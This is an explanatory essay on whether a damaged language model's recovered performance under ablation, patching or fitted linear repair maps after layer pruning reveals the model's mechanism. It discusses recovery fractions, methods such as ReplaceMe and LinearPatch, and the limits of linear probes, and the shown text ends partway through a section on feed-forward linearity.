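# Whether recovering task performance under intervention reveals the mechanism a model uses

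## What does it mean to disturb a language model and recover its performance?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. To learn what the network computes when it makes a prediction, researchers often disturb it by altering some of its internal numbers or removing some of its layers, and measure how far its score on a task falls. Then they put something back and measure how much of the score returns. The repair can be quite crude. For instance, after deleting a run of layers, engineers can fit a single matrix on a small sample of text, insert it where the layers were, and recover much of the lost performance. Whether this recovery shows that the matrix does the same job as the layers depends on what the deletion took away and on what counts as doing the same job.

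### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. The network first splits the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, and all of them work by addition:

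stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

Attention heads carry information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. It passes the sum through learned matrices and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and information added to it stays there until a later component cancels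 it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components in different layers or at different positions affect one another only through the stream.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum, with one contribution from each head, one from each feed-forward block and one from the original embedding. The sum is exact only if one treats layer normalisation, which rescales the vector, as fixed. Damaging a component therefore affects the logits both directly, by changing its own contribution, and indirectly, by changing the inputs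 to later components.

### Five ways to do damage

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. Most disturbances overwrite a chosen activation and let the rest of the network compute from the new values.

- Zero ablation sets a component's output to a vector of zeros, so the component adds nothing to the stream on any input.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Whatever the component adds on every text survives, and whatever depended on this particular text is lost.
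- Resample ablation substitutes the output the same component gave on another text. The vector is a natural one, but it carries information about the wrong input.
- Added noise blurs an activation, usually the embeddings of the key tokens. Some of the original information can get through: Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that slightly weaker noise than the usual dose may leave the model still giving the right answer.
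- Layer deletion feeds the stream from before the gap straight into the first layer after it. Every update those layers would have made goes missing at once, at every position.

The same component can look vital under one of these ablations and dispensable under another, because a fall in the score mixes two effects. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call them deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, either because later layers treat the text as a different text or because they receive a combination of values that never arose in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant vector that does the least harm when it replaces a component's output. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra harm from zeros, averages or resampled values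 must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early open model, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampled values and 33% as much as the mean, so most of the damage from these standard ablations was spoofing.

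Zeros are the worst replacement values here. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, a submodel has to keep more components to perform well when zeros replace the rest.

Code meant to zero a head can do so incorrectly. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer through one matrix before adding them to the stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the vector after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. On a word-copying task, the faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated measures of how much each head mattered (a correlation of 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap.

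### The recovery fraction

The usual summary of a repair is the share of the lost performance that it brings back:

recovery fraction = (recovered − disturbed) / (clean − disturbed)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when intact, 30% after a disturbance and 70% after a repair. The disturbance lowered the score by 50 points and the repair restored 40 of them, so the recovery fraction is 40/50, or 0.8. A value of 0 means the repair did nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole loss. The fraction is negative if the repair lowers the score further. It can also exceed 1, because some heads reliably lower a model's score on a task, and a repair that restores only the helpful heads can raise the score above its intact level. The fraction is unreliable when the disturbance had little effect. If the score fell only from 80% to 78%, one point of chance variation in the repaired score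 moves the fraction by 0.5. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) therefore discards test pairs with a small denominator, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task.

The same repair can give very different recovery fractions depending on the metric. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one is 4 in the intact model, −1 after the disturbance and 1.5 after the repair. The recovery fraction measured by this logit difference is 0.5. The probabilities of the right answer are 98%, 27% and 82%, which give a recovery fraction of 0.77. Measured by accuracy, the recovery fraction is 1, because the model's answer goes from right to wrong and back to right.

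Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to logits but not to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But they point out that if a disturbance has left the model confident in a wrong answer, further damage that makes it give all answers equal logits will also raise the difference. If the clean value is 3 and the disturbed value is −3, equal logits give a difference of 0 and a recovery fraction of 0.5.

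Accuracy has a similar problem when guessing can earn marks. On a test with four options, chance is 25%, so the disturbed model in the worked example was barely better than a guesser. Subtracting 25 from all three scores doesn't change the recovery fraction, because the subtraction cancels. The problem arises when scores are at or below chance. While a disturbed model is guessing, accuracy can't show how badly it is damaged. A badly damaged model may also score 0% because it has stopped naming any of the options. A repair that only makes it print one of the four letters at random raises its score to 25%. Against a clean score of 80%, that is a recovery fraction of 0.31, even though the repair restored no knowledge of the answers. Huang reports that GPT-2 small gets 0.0% on simple sums, where accuracy can't fall any further but the log-probability of the correct answer still goes up and down.

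The recovery fraction also depends on the disturbance, because the performance lost to the disturbance is the denominator. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested the same repair after two kinds of damage to the John-and-Mary sentences. The repair put back the clean outputs of a few heads in the middle of the process. It restored the whole logit difference, with a fraction of 1.04, when they had swapped one name for the other, but only 0.49 when they had added noise to the same token. They suspect that the noise pushes later heads into states outside their normal range, where correct inputs from the restored heads are no longer enough.

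Li and Janson's figures give a starker example if we read them as recovery fractions, with zero ablation as the disturbance and the best constant vector as the repair. For the median component, the repair removes 89% of the damage, even though the vector is the same for every sentence and so holds no information about any particular one.

### Three things that go by the name of recovery

In activation patching, the experimenter puts back an activation that the model computed in an undamaged run. In the standard procedure, as Zhang and Nanda describe it, the experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", then runs it on the second prompt again with one stored activation copied in from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was sufficient to restore the answer in that setting. The model may have computed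 the answer earlier, because a stored activation contains the results of everything upstream. Copying the entire residual stream at every position after any one layer therefore guarantees complete recovery.

Patching is more informative when it restores only part of what the disturbance removed. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed a head in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it did arithmetic on clock times. Restoring the head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions. So the head's output matters while the model processes the question, and hardly at all afterwards.

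Performance can also be recovered with a fitted map. *ReplaceMe* (2025) and *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) both delete layers and insert a linear or affine function, fitted on a small calibration set, to approximate what the deleted layers would have added. When the repaired model is in use, it receives no values from an undamaged run. The map's input is the feed-forward output of the last layer before the gap in *ReplaceMe* and the full residual stream in *SHIFT-LLM*. Its output depends only on that input and the fitted coefficients, and the intact model may never have computed the resulting vector.

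Performance sometimes returns without anyone inserting anything. When an experimenter ablates a head, later heads may increase their contributions and make up part of the loss; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 of the original effect. This self-repair happens during the disturbed run, so the "disturbed" score in the formula already includes it, and the damage looks smaller before any deliberate repair begins. Self-repair also differs from how a model handles misspelt or missing words in its prompt, which Garg and Beck (2026) study as a separate problem in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They point out that a matching output from a corrupted prompt does not show that the model preserved the computation, and the same is true when layers are damaged.

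### From recovery to mechanism

The mechanism of a behaviour consists of the intermediate quantities the intact model computes for it and the causal routes by which they produce the output. Zhang and Nanda summarise a fairly detailed proposal for the John-and-Mary sentences. In this proposal, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others largely determine where the "name mover" heads attend, and the name movers copy the name they attend to into the prediction. Each step is a claim about what the model computes and what depends on it, and each could be false of a different network that gives the same answers.

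Quirke observes that studies often assign a role to a component when removing it harms a behaviour, its activation contains readable information about the task, and restoring it repairs the harm. Without the part about readable information, and with any repair allowed, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Under the disturbance, the model's performance fell.
2. With the repair in place, performance came back.
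3. Therefore the repair does what the intact model does.

Both premises are about scores, but the conclusion is ambiguous. It may mean only that the repaired model gives about the same answers as the intact one on the inputs tested, which adds little to the second premise. Or it may mean that the repair computes the same intermediate quantities and passes them along the same routes. This second claim is more interesting, but it needs the further premise that nothing except the model's own computation, or a close equivalent, could have restored the score. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) does not assume this about failures that arose without deliberate damage. Its intervention restored missing behaviour in 19 of 30 test cases on a smaller model, and the paper takes this to show what the intervention could do, not how the failure arose.

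The extra premise is generally false. The constant vector that repairs most of the damage from zeroing is the same for every input, so it cannot be performing the component's computation. A fitted map is a harder case because its output varies with the input and might approximate the missing computation. How closely it can do so depends on what it is fitted to do.

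## How does a learned linear map restore a damaged model?

Engineers who delete layers usually fit the repair map to activations, without reference to any task. They record the residual stream before and after the layers they plan to remove, then fit a matrix that approximately maps the first vector to the second. If the later layers then receive roughly the same vectors as before, the model should give roughly the same answers.

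An early version, described in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used a small neural network trained on activations from 30,000 pieces of text. Newer methods use a single matrix, which needs less text and can often be computed in one step.

### Fitting the map

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the site. Most methods look for a run of layers that barely changes the direction of the stream.
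2. Run the intact model on a small sample of text, the calibration text, and store the stream before and after those layers at every token position.
3. Find the matrix that best predicts the "after" vectors from the "before" vectors.
4. Delete the layers and insert the matrix in the gap, leaving every other weight alone.
5. Score the intact, damaged and repaired models on tasks that played no part in the fitting.

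Strictly, the "before" vectors should come from the damaged model, because that is where the map will be used. If the deleted layers are consecutive, both models produce the same "before" vectors, because nothing upstream of the gap has changed. With several separate gaps, an imperfect repair at the first changes the input to the second. *SHIFT-LLM* tested whether this matters by refitting each map on activations from the partly repaired model. The average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, changed by less than half a point.

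For step 3, *SHIFT-LLM* lets the incoming stream pass through the gap unchanged and uses the map to predict only the update that the deleted layer would have added. The solution has a closed form:

X = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀΔ

- H holds the inputs. Each row is the stream vector for one token as it enters the deleted layer, with a 1 appended. With N tokens and d entries in the stream, H has N rows and d + 1 columns.
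- Δ holds the targets. Each row is the stream after the layer minus the stream before it, for the same token.
- X is the fitted map. Its first d rows form the matrix that multiplies the stream, and its last row is a constant vector that the map adds for every token.
- λ is a positive number that the engineer chooses, and I is the identity matrix. The raised T means transpose and the raised −1 means inverse.

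This X minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all tokens and entries, plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of X. The second term, the "ridge" in ridge regression, discourages large coefficients that fit noise in the sample and guarantees the inverse exists.

The arithmetic is easier to follow if the stream is a single number. Suppose the states 1, 2 and 3 enter the deleted layers, and in the intact model 2.1, 3.9 and 6.2 came out. Leave out the constant and the ridge term, and predict the outputs directly. The formula then reduces to the sum of input times output, divided by the sum of squared inputs:

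slope = (1 × 2.1 + 2 × 3.9 + 3 × 6.2) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 28.5 / 14 ≈ 2.04

The damaged model passes the inputs on unchanged, so its squared errors are 1.1², 1.9² and 3.2², which add up to 15.06. The map gives about 2.04, 4.07 and 6.11, and its squared errors add up to about 0.04.

Predicting the updates (1.1, 1.9 and 3.2) instead gives a slope of 14.5/14, or about 1.04. Adding back the 1 for the stream that passes through gives 2.04 again. But the two fits differ once there is a ridge term. With λ = 1, the direct fit gives 28.5/15 = 1.90 and the update fit gives 1 + 14.5/15 ≈ 1.97. The penalty pulls the direct map towards zero, which would erase the stream, and the update fit towards leaving the stream unchanged.

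In a real model, the choice between the update and direct versions can decide whether the repair works. *SHIFT-LLM* removed a quarter of the layers of the small open model Qwen2-1.5B, which left an average accuracy of 45.8%. The update version raised it to 46.9% and the direct version lowered it to 37.0%, although both can represent the same functions. The paper attributes the gap to the update version's better starting assumption. Part of the gap may also come from a later step that compresses each fitted matrix to rank 64, since a direct map compressed this way would lose most of the stream.

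The three-number example also shows why step 5 needs fresh data. The calibration sample contained nothing above 3, so for a state of 10 the map predicts about 20.4 regardless of what the deleted layers would have done with it. *SHIFT-LLM* fits its maps on 256 samples of C4, a collection of web text, and tests them on seven question sets that it uses for nothing else. *Olica* (2025) thins out feed-forward blocks instead of deleting whole layers. Before the repair, it measures how well a linear model predicts the error that the thinning caused, and it corrects only the layers where the prediction is good.

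### ReplaceMe

*ReplaceMe* removes one run of consecutive layers. For a chosen run length, it computes the cosine distance between the stream entering and leaving each possible run, averaged over the calibration text, and deletes the run with the smallest distance. In a test that removed each run of eight layers from Llama 3 8B in turn, accuracy after repair was highest where the cosine distance was lowest. Straight-line distance was a bad guide to which run to remove, perhaps because stream vectors tend to grow with depth, which makes early layers look less active than they are.

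Call the feed-forward output of the last layer before the gap M, the stream that M is about to join Y, and the stream that used to leave the deleted run L. The aim is a matrix T that brings MT + Y close to L. Least squares gives

T = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ(L − Y)

A second version minimises cosine distance instead. This problem has no closed-form solution, so the map starts as the identity matrix and gradient descent adjusts it over ten passes through the calibration data.

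Because T acts directly on M, an engineer can merge it into the existing weights. A feed-forward block ends by multiplying a vector z by a matrix W, and (zW)T equals z(WT), so the engineer can store WT in place of W. The repaired model has no added parameters and has the same structure as an ordinary model with fewer layers. However, T uses only M as input. A separate map that received the full stream did slightly better, with an average accuracy of 64.0% against 63.4%.

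The main experiments used about 8,000 samples from SlimOrca, a set of instructions with answers generated by ChatGPT. *ReplaceMe* estimates that a reliable fit needs d² tokens, or about 16,000 samples for Llama 3 8B, but accuracy was almost the same with only 1,000. The estimate is probably too high, because the linear map T has d² unknowns and each token supplies d equations. A few thousand varied tokens are therefore enough to determine T, and additional tokens only average out noise. Perplexity, however, kept improving with more data.

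The kind of calibration text used to fit the map mattered more than the amount. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept 82.5% of its average score when a quarter of the model was removed and nothing was inserted. A least-squares map fitted on SlimOrca raised this to 89.6%, while one fitted on plain web text lowered it to 80.5%. Matching the calibration text to the test helped further. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the intact model scored 93%. The repaired model scored 85.8% after general calibration and 89% after calibration on SciQ's training questions. The map was not fitted on the test questions, but the 89% is weaker evidence of how the repaired model would do on other tasks.

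*ReplaceMe* claims to remove up to 25% of a model and keep about 90% of its performance without retraining. On Llama 2 7B, the cosine version kept 92.5% of the average score over ten benchmarks, and the least-squares version kept 89.9%. The best competing method tested kept 92.0%, with retraining. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the cosine version kept 90.9% over six benchmarks. Larger models lost less at the same 25% cut. A 1-billion-parameter Llama kept 87.7%, and a 70-billion-parameter one kept 96.6%. The method also beat plain deletion on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

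The share of performance kept makes the repair look more successful than the recovery fraction does. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept 82.5% of its score after plain deletion, and the cosine map restored 8.4 of the 17.5 percentage points lost, a recovery fraction of 0.48. The share kept also includes points that guessing would earn. Three of the six benchmarks offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would average 37.5%. The repaired model's 63.4% is 91% of the intact model's 69.7%, but its margin over guessing is only about 80% of the intact model's margin.

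The recovery fraction also depends on the metric. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, and a perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the intact model had a perplexity of 3.1, the damaged model 2,217 and the repaired model 15.9. The recovery fraction for this repair is 0.99 in perplexity, 0.75 in log perplexity and 0.48 in accuracy.

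*ReplaceMe* also tested restricted matrices. A diagonal matrix, which can only rescale each entry of the vector, kept 88.4% of the model's accuracy, with a perplexity of 89. An orthogonal matrix, which can rotate and reflect but not rescale, kept 85.7%, with a perplexity of 701. The unrestricted least-squares matrix kept 89.6%, with a perplexity of 21. Much of the map's contribution to accuracy therefore comes from correcting scale.

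### LinearPatch

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) introduce the second method in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* and attribute the damage entirely to scale. The typical size of each entry in the residual stream differs from layer to layer, so the first layer after a cut receives numbers of the wrong magnitude. When they corrected the magnitudes and then multiplied the whole vector by a common factor, perplexity got rapidly worse as the factor moved away from 1.

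Their correction, LinearPatch, uses a ratio instead of regression. For each entry of the stream, it divides the average absolute value after the deleted run by the average absolute value before it. In the three-number example this is (2.1 + 3.9 + 6.2)/(1 + 2 + 3), or about 2.03, almost the same as the least-squares slope. The agreement depends on the signs, though. If the outputs had been −2.1, −3.9 and −6.2, least squares would have given −2.04 and the ratio would still have been +2.03.

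A few tokens complicate the averages. At the marker that opens a text, and at some punctuation marks, single entries can exceed 1,000, so a ratio that suits these tokens may suit no others. The remedy is to rotate the stream first with a Hadamard matrix, which spreads each entry evenly over all the others. In two dimensions it turns (1000, 0) into roughly (707, 707). Write R for the rotation and D for the diagonal matrix of ratios, now measured on the rotated vectors. The inserted matrix is

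P = R D Rᵀ

which rotates, rescales and rotates back. With nine layers removed from Llama 2 7B, the rotation cut the spread of the ratios across tokens from 2,138 to 230.

Only d of P's entries are free, which means 4,096 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter Llama, compared with almost 17 million for an unrestricted map. That may be why 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, are enough. The calculation takes about 30 seconds, and using 512 passages made no real difference.

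Chen, Bai and colleagues tested rescaling with and without the rotation on Llama 2 7B after deleting nine of its 32 layers. The deletion raised average perplexity over three text collections from 11.7 to 56.1. Rescaling alone reduced it to 33.7, and adding the rotation reduced it to 30.3. One of the collections is WikiText-2 itself, so the other two are a fairer test. Perplexity improved on those too, falling on C4 from 36.1 to 19.3, compared with 7.0 for the intact model.

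The results on nine question-answering benchmarks look like this. The recovery fractions follow from the average accuracies, and the layer numbers count from zero.

| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Deleted | Patched | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 of 32 | 69.98 | 60.59 | 62.42 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 of 32 | 69.98 | 56.52 | 59.14 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 of 40 | 73.07 | 65.85 | 68.26 | 0.33 |
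| Llama 2 13B | 10 of 40 | 73.07 | 64.61 | 66.05 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 of 32 (23–27) | 73.44 | 66.74 | 69.15 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 of 32 (22–28) | 73.44 | 61.54 | 64.42 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 of 32 (23–29) | 73.44 | 44.29 | 54.28 | 0.34 |

The paper's headline result is that Llama 3 8B retained 94.15% of its performance with five layers removed and the patch applied. Without the patch, it retained 90.84%, so even here the patch restored only about a third of the lost performance. Training P further to match the intact model's output probabilities raised retention to 95.16%.

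### Where the repairs break down

Both methods work best on shallow cuts. *ReplaceMe* gives a series of average accuracies at increasing depth, again over the six benchmarks on which a guesser would score 37.5%. (Its scores at 25% differ from those above, so the series is best read on its own.)

| Share removed | Deletion only | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 59.9 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 50.4 | 60.7 |
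| 37.5% | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| 50% | 30.4 | 38.6 |

With half the model removed, the map still adds eight points, but this only raises the score from below chance to just above it. The developers accept that large cuts need retraining, and note that the retraining can be limited to the inserted matrix.

Chen, Bai and colleagues kept their cuts below 30%, and within that range how much they cut sometimes mattered less than exactly where. Shifting a seven-layer cut in Llama 3 8B by one layer lowered the unpatched score from 61.5% to 44.3%. Even with the patch, the score after the worse cut remained below 61.5%.

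The same patch can also help on one test and hurt on another. After the better seven-layer cut, the patch raised the question-answering average by almost three points. On MMLU, a large exam covering many school and university subjects, deleting the layers lowered the score from 64.8% to 62.0%, and adding the patch lowered it further to 56.5%. Chen, Bai and colleagues warn that layer removal may harm complex reasoning more than simple question answering.

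A repaired model can keep most of its multiple-choice accuracy and still fail at written arithmetic. Chen, Hu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of Llama 2 7B with a trained network, and the repaired model kept 93.1% of its accuracy over twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that a model has to work out in writing, the intact model scored 16.5%, the damaged one 1.97% and the repaired one 2.16%. The replacement recovered hardly any of the lost accuracy on GSM8K, even though it was more flexible than a linear map.

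*SHIFT-LLM* tested *ReplaceMe* and found that it does not help reliably even at a 25% cut. The test ran the least-squares version on four models, each with two ways of choosing the layers, after calibration on 256 samples of C4. *ReplaceMe* lowered average accuracy in four of the eight cases, by as much as 7.1 points on the chat model Vicuna-7B, and raised it in the others, by as much as 14.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B. *SHIFT-LLM* proposes a competing method, and it calibrated on plain web text, which *ReplaceMe* had already found to be a poor choice. Still, the test shows how much the result depends on the model and the calibration. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) similarly reports that which layers look removable, the first step of the procedure, depends on the calibration data and the objective as well as on the model.

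The maps in *SHIFT-LLM* sometimes made the damaged model worse. On Vicuna-7B, they lowered the score by 4.4 points under one rule for choosing layers. They also caused losses under another rule, and the losses that the paper rechecked persisted when the maps were fitted on other kinds of text. When randomly chosen layers were deleted from Qwen2-1.5B, the maps lowered accuracy from 38.2% to 36.1%. *SHIFT-LLM* attributes this to the random choice removing layers whose updates are too complex for an affine map. That may be right, but the drop is weak evidence for it, because the damaged model was already close to the 35.7% or so that guessing would average on those seven benchmarks.

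### What counts as success

Even a held-out accuracy score can overstate how much of the original model survives. Chen, Hu and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a pruned version on 3,498 reading-comprehension questions. The pruned model answered 1,291 correctly and the intact one 1,243, but 305 answers had changed from right to wrong and 353 from wrong to right. The intact model's confidence had been lower on these questions than on the rest, which suggests that many of the new correct answers were correct by chance.

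They therefore proposed a measure called stability, the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, with more weight on questions where the intact model was confident. With the trained network in place, Llama 2 7B kept 93.1% of its accuracy over the twelve benchmarks but had a stability of 83.7%. Stability is a stricter test of resemblance than accuracy, but it still compares only answers.

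All these methods aim at compression, so their developers judge them by accuracy, perplexity, speed and memory. *SHIFT-LLM*, for example, reports that a 25% cut to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the maps in place reduced latency from 58.3 to 44.9 milliseconds. *ReplaceMe* describes its matrix as an approximation of the deleted layers, and Chen, Hu and colleagues write of approximating the layers' functionality. They mean that the replacement outputs a vector similar to the one the deleted layers would have produced, and that the model largely keeps its scores. A matrix that reached the same scores by a different computation would be just as good for compression, so the developers had no reason to check whether theirs did.

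## What does a successful linear recovery show about the model?

A repair map applies the same coefficients to every prompt, so any variation in its output across prompts must come from the vectors it reads. When a map fitted to the residual stream restores a model's answers, the stream therefore still contained the information behind those answers on the inputs tested. That information was linearly accessible, since one matrix multiplication was enough to put it into a form the later layers could use.

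The claim that the information was present follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let Z be the right answer, h the vectors the map reads and T(h) its output. Then

I(Z; T(h)) ≤ I(Z; h)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies the inequality to the last steps of a language model and gives a small example. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logit for 0 is always 0, and the logit for 1 is −2 when 0 is right and −1 when 1 is right. This model always answers 0 and scores 50%, although its second logit reveals the right answer every time. Adding 1.5 to that logit raises the score to 100%. The repair is the same number on every question, so all the information about the answers was already there.

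A successful linear recovery is weaker evidence when the site is a single component, because the rest of the residual stream bypasses it. Li and Janson's constant vectors show that a repair there can succeed without using any information from the site, so a linear map's success is evidence about the site only to the extent that the map outperforms the best constant.

### Present, accessible and used

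Information about the prompt is present almost everywhere in an intact model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final vector at the last position. The result covers standard transformers with smooth activation functions, at random initialisation and after training, though rounding the numbers can break it. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions in one layer. That algorithm has to search through candidate tokens, whereas a repair map only multiplies by a matrix. A successful recovery is therefore informative because it shows that the information can be accessed linearly.

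A linear probe, which is a linear map that predicts a chosen quantity from activations, can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small untrained network, and fitted a linear probe to recover the original pair. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probe recovered the pair almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. But the two networks were organised very differently. The original pair accounted for about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's output and, with one training setting, over 99% in the trained network's.

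Similar results come from real data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on a network that designs molecules scored almost as well before training as after it. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so the probes did not detect what training had achieved.

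A linear map can also succeed when the model doesn't use the information. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia, a family of open models, through pretraining. The hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter version encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural earlier in training than the model's final matrix expressed it. A probe can choose whichever direction best separates the two cases, but the model can only use the difference between its final matrix's rows for the two possible answers. If the states differ along some other direction, the probe succeeds and the model still gets the answer wrong. A linear map also extracted performance that a smaller Pythia did not have at training step 256. Replacing that model's final matrix with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats, which cuts perplexity by a factor of about 4.5.

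Researchers have to intervene to test directly whether a model uses the information a probe recovers. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Predicting a closing bracket requires knowing which unclosed bracket came most recently. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. Removing the directions the probe used had no effect on accuracy. Blocking the attention link from each closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

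The model still makes some use of depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine attention weights, they found that the depth and distance directions help direct attention. Their models are also tiny, but *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examines a larger one, the open model OLMo-2-1B. A probe on that model could read the ideal estimate of a hidden variable in a sequence-prediction task, but swapping in activations that should have changed the estimate failed to steer the output, even when the swap replaced the full residual vector.

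### Damage that algebra can undo

In the limiting case, a perfect recovery tells us nothing about how the model works. Suppose the disturbance is an invertible linear change to the stream, h′ = m + A(h − m), where m is a fixed vector and A is a matrix with an inverse. The repair

h = m + A⁻¹(h′ − m)

restores every vector exactly. If A rotates the plane by 90 degrees about the origin, it sends (3, 1) to (−1, 3), and rotating back returns (3, 1). The disturbed model may produce gibberish, because its later layers expect the old coordinates. The repaired model matches the intact one on every input and every metric, so the recovery fraction is 1 wherever the disturbance did any harm. All of this would be equally true of a model with random weights. Nor does anyone need to know A in advance, since least squares can find the inverse from d + 1 suitably varied examples for a stream with d entries.

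In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) use the same algebra to show that refitting an affine readout can compensate for any invertible change of this kind. For three open models and seven traits, such as sycophancy and optimism, they trained probes to predict whether the model had been instructed to show a trait. Average accuracy was 89.3%, where chance is 50%. They then applied a filter that shrinks some directions in the activations without deleting any, and new probes trained on the filtered activations also averaged 89.3%.

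LEACE erases the information a linear probe could use to predict a given label. Deleting one direction with LEACE lowered the accuracy of newly trained probes to 66.3%, compared with 89.3% after deleting a random direction. A non-linear method may still be able to recover the label, as Razdan and Balamurugan point out, so the lower accuracy shows only that the label is harder to recover linearly.

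No map, linear or not, can fully undo a disturbance that makes two different vectors identical. If zeroing the second entry turns both (3, 1) and (3, 5) into (3, 0), the map must give the same output for both. It can still do well on average if the lost entry can usually be predicted from what remains. Suppose the second entry is nearly always twice the first. A map can then send (3, 0) to (3, 6), which will be wrong only for inputs that break the pattern. Its success shows that the stream held the same information in both entries.

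Some disturbances fall between the two cases because they are invertible in principle but not in practice. If a disturbance multiplies the inputs 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier ridge-regression example by 0.1, the exact repair multiplies them by 10. With a ridge penalty of 1, the fitted repair multiplies them by only 1.4/1.14, or about 1.2, which leaves them at about 12% of their original size. A failed recovery can therefore result from the penalty, noise or too little data, even when the information survived.

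Layer deletion leaves the stream entering the gap undamaged but removes the function that the deleted layers applied to it, so it belongs to neither group. The closer that function was to linear, the better a linear map can replace it.

### How linear are the feed-forward blocks?

Feed-forward blocks are the easiest parts of a model to test because a linear map at one position receives the same input as the block. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) used 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to fit a closed-form ridge regression from the input to the output of individual blocks. He then replaced one block at a time with its linear fit, without changing the rest of the model, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text.

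| Model | Parameters | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

So for many blocks, a single matrix does nearly as well as the original. Balogh suggests this is because GELU, the activation function in these blocks, is close to a straight line over most of its range, and because small deviations tend to average out over thousands of units. But the results in the table come from replacing one block at a time. When he replaced twelve of GPT-2 Medium's 24 blocks together, perplexity rose by 246% before any retraining.

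The fit can also be scored without running the rest of the model, by the share of variance in the block's output that it explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

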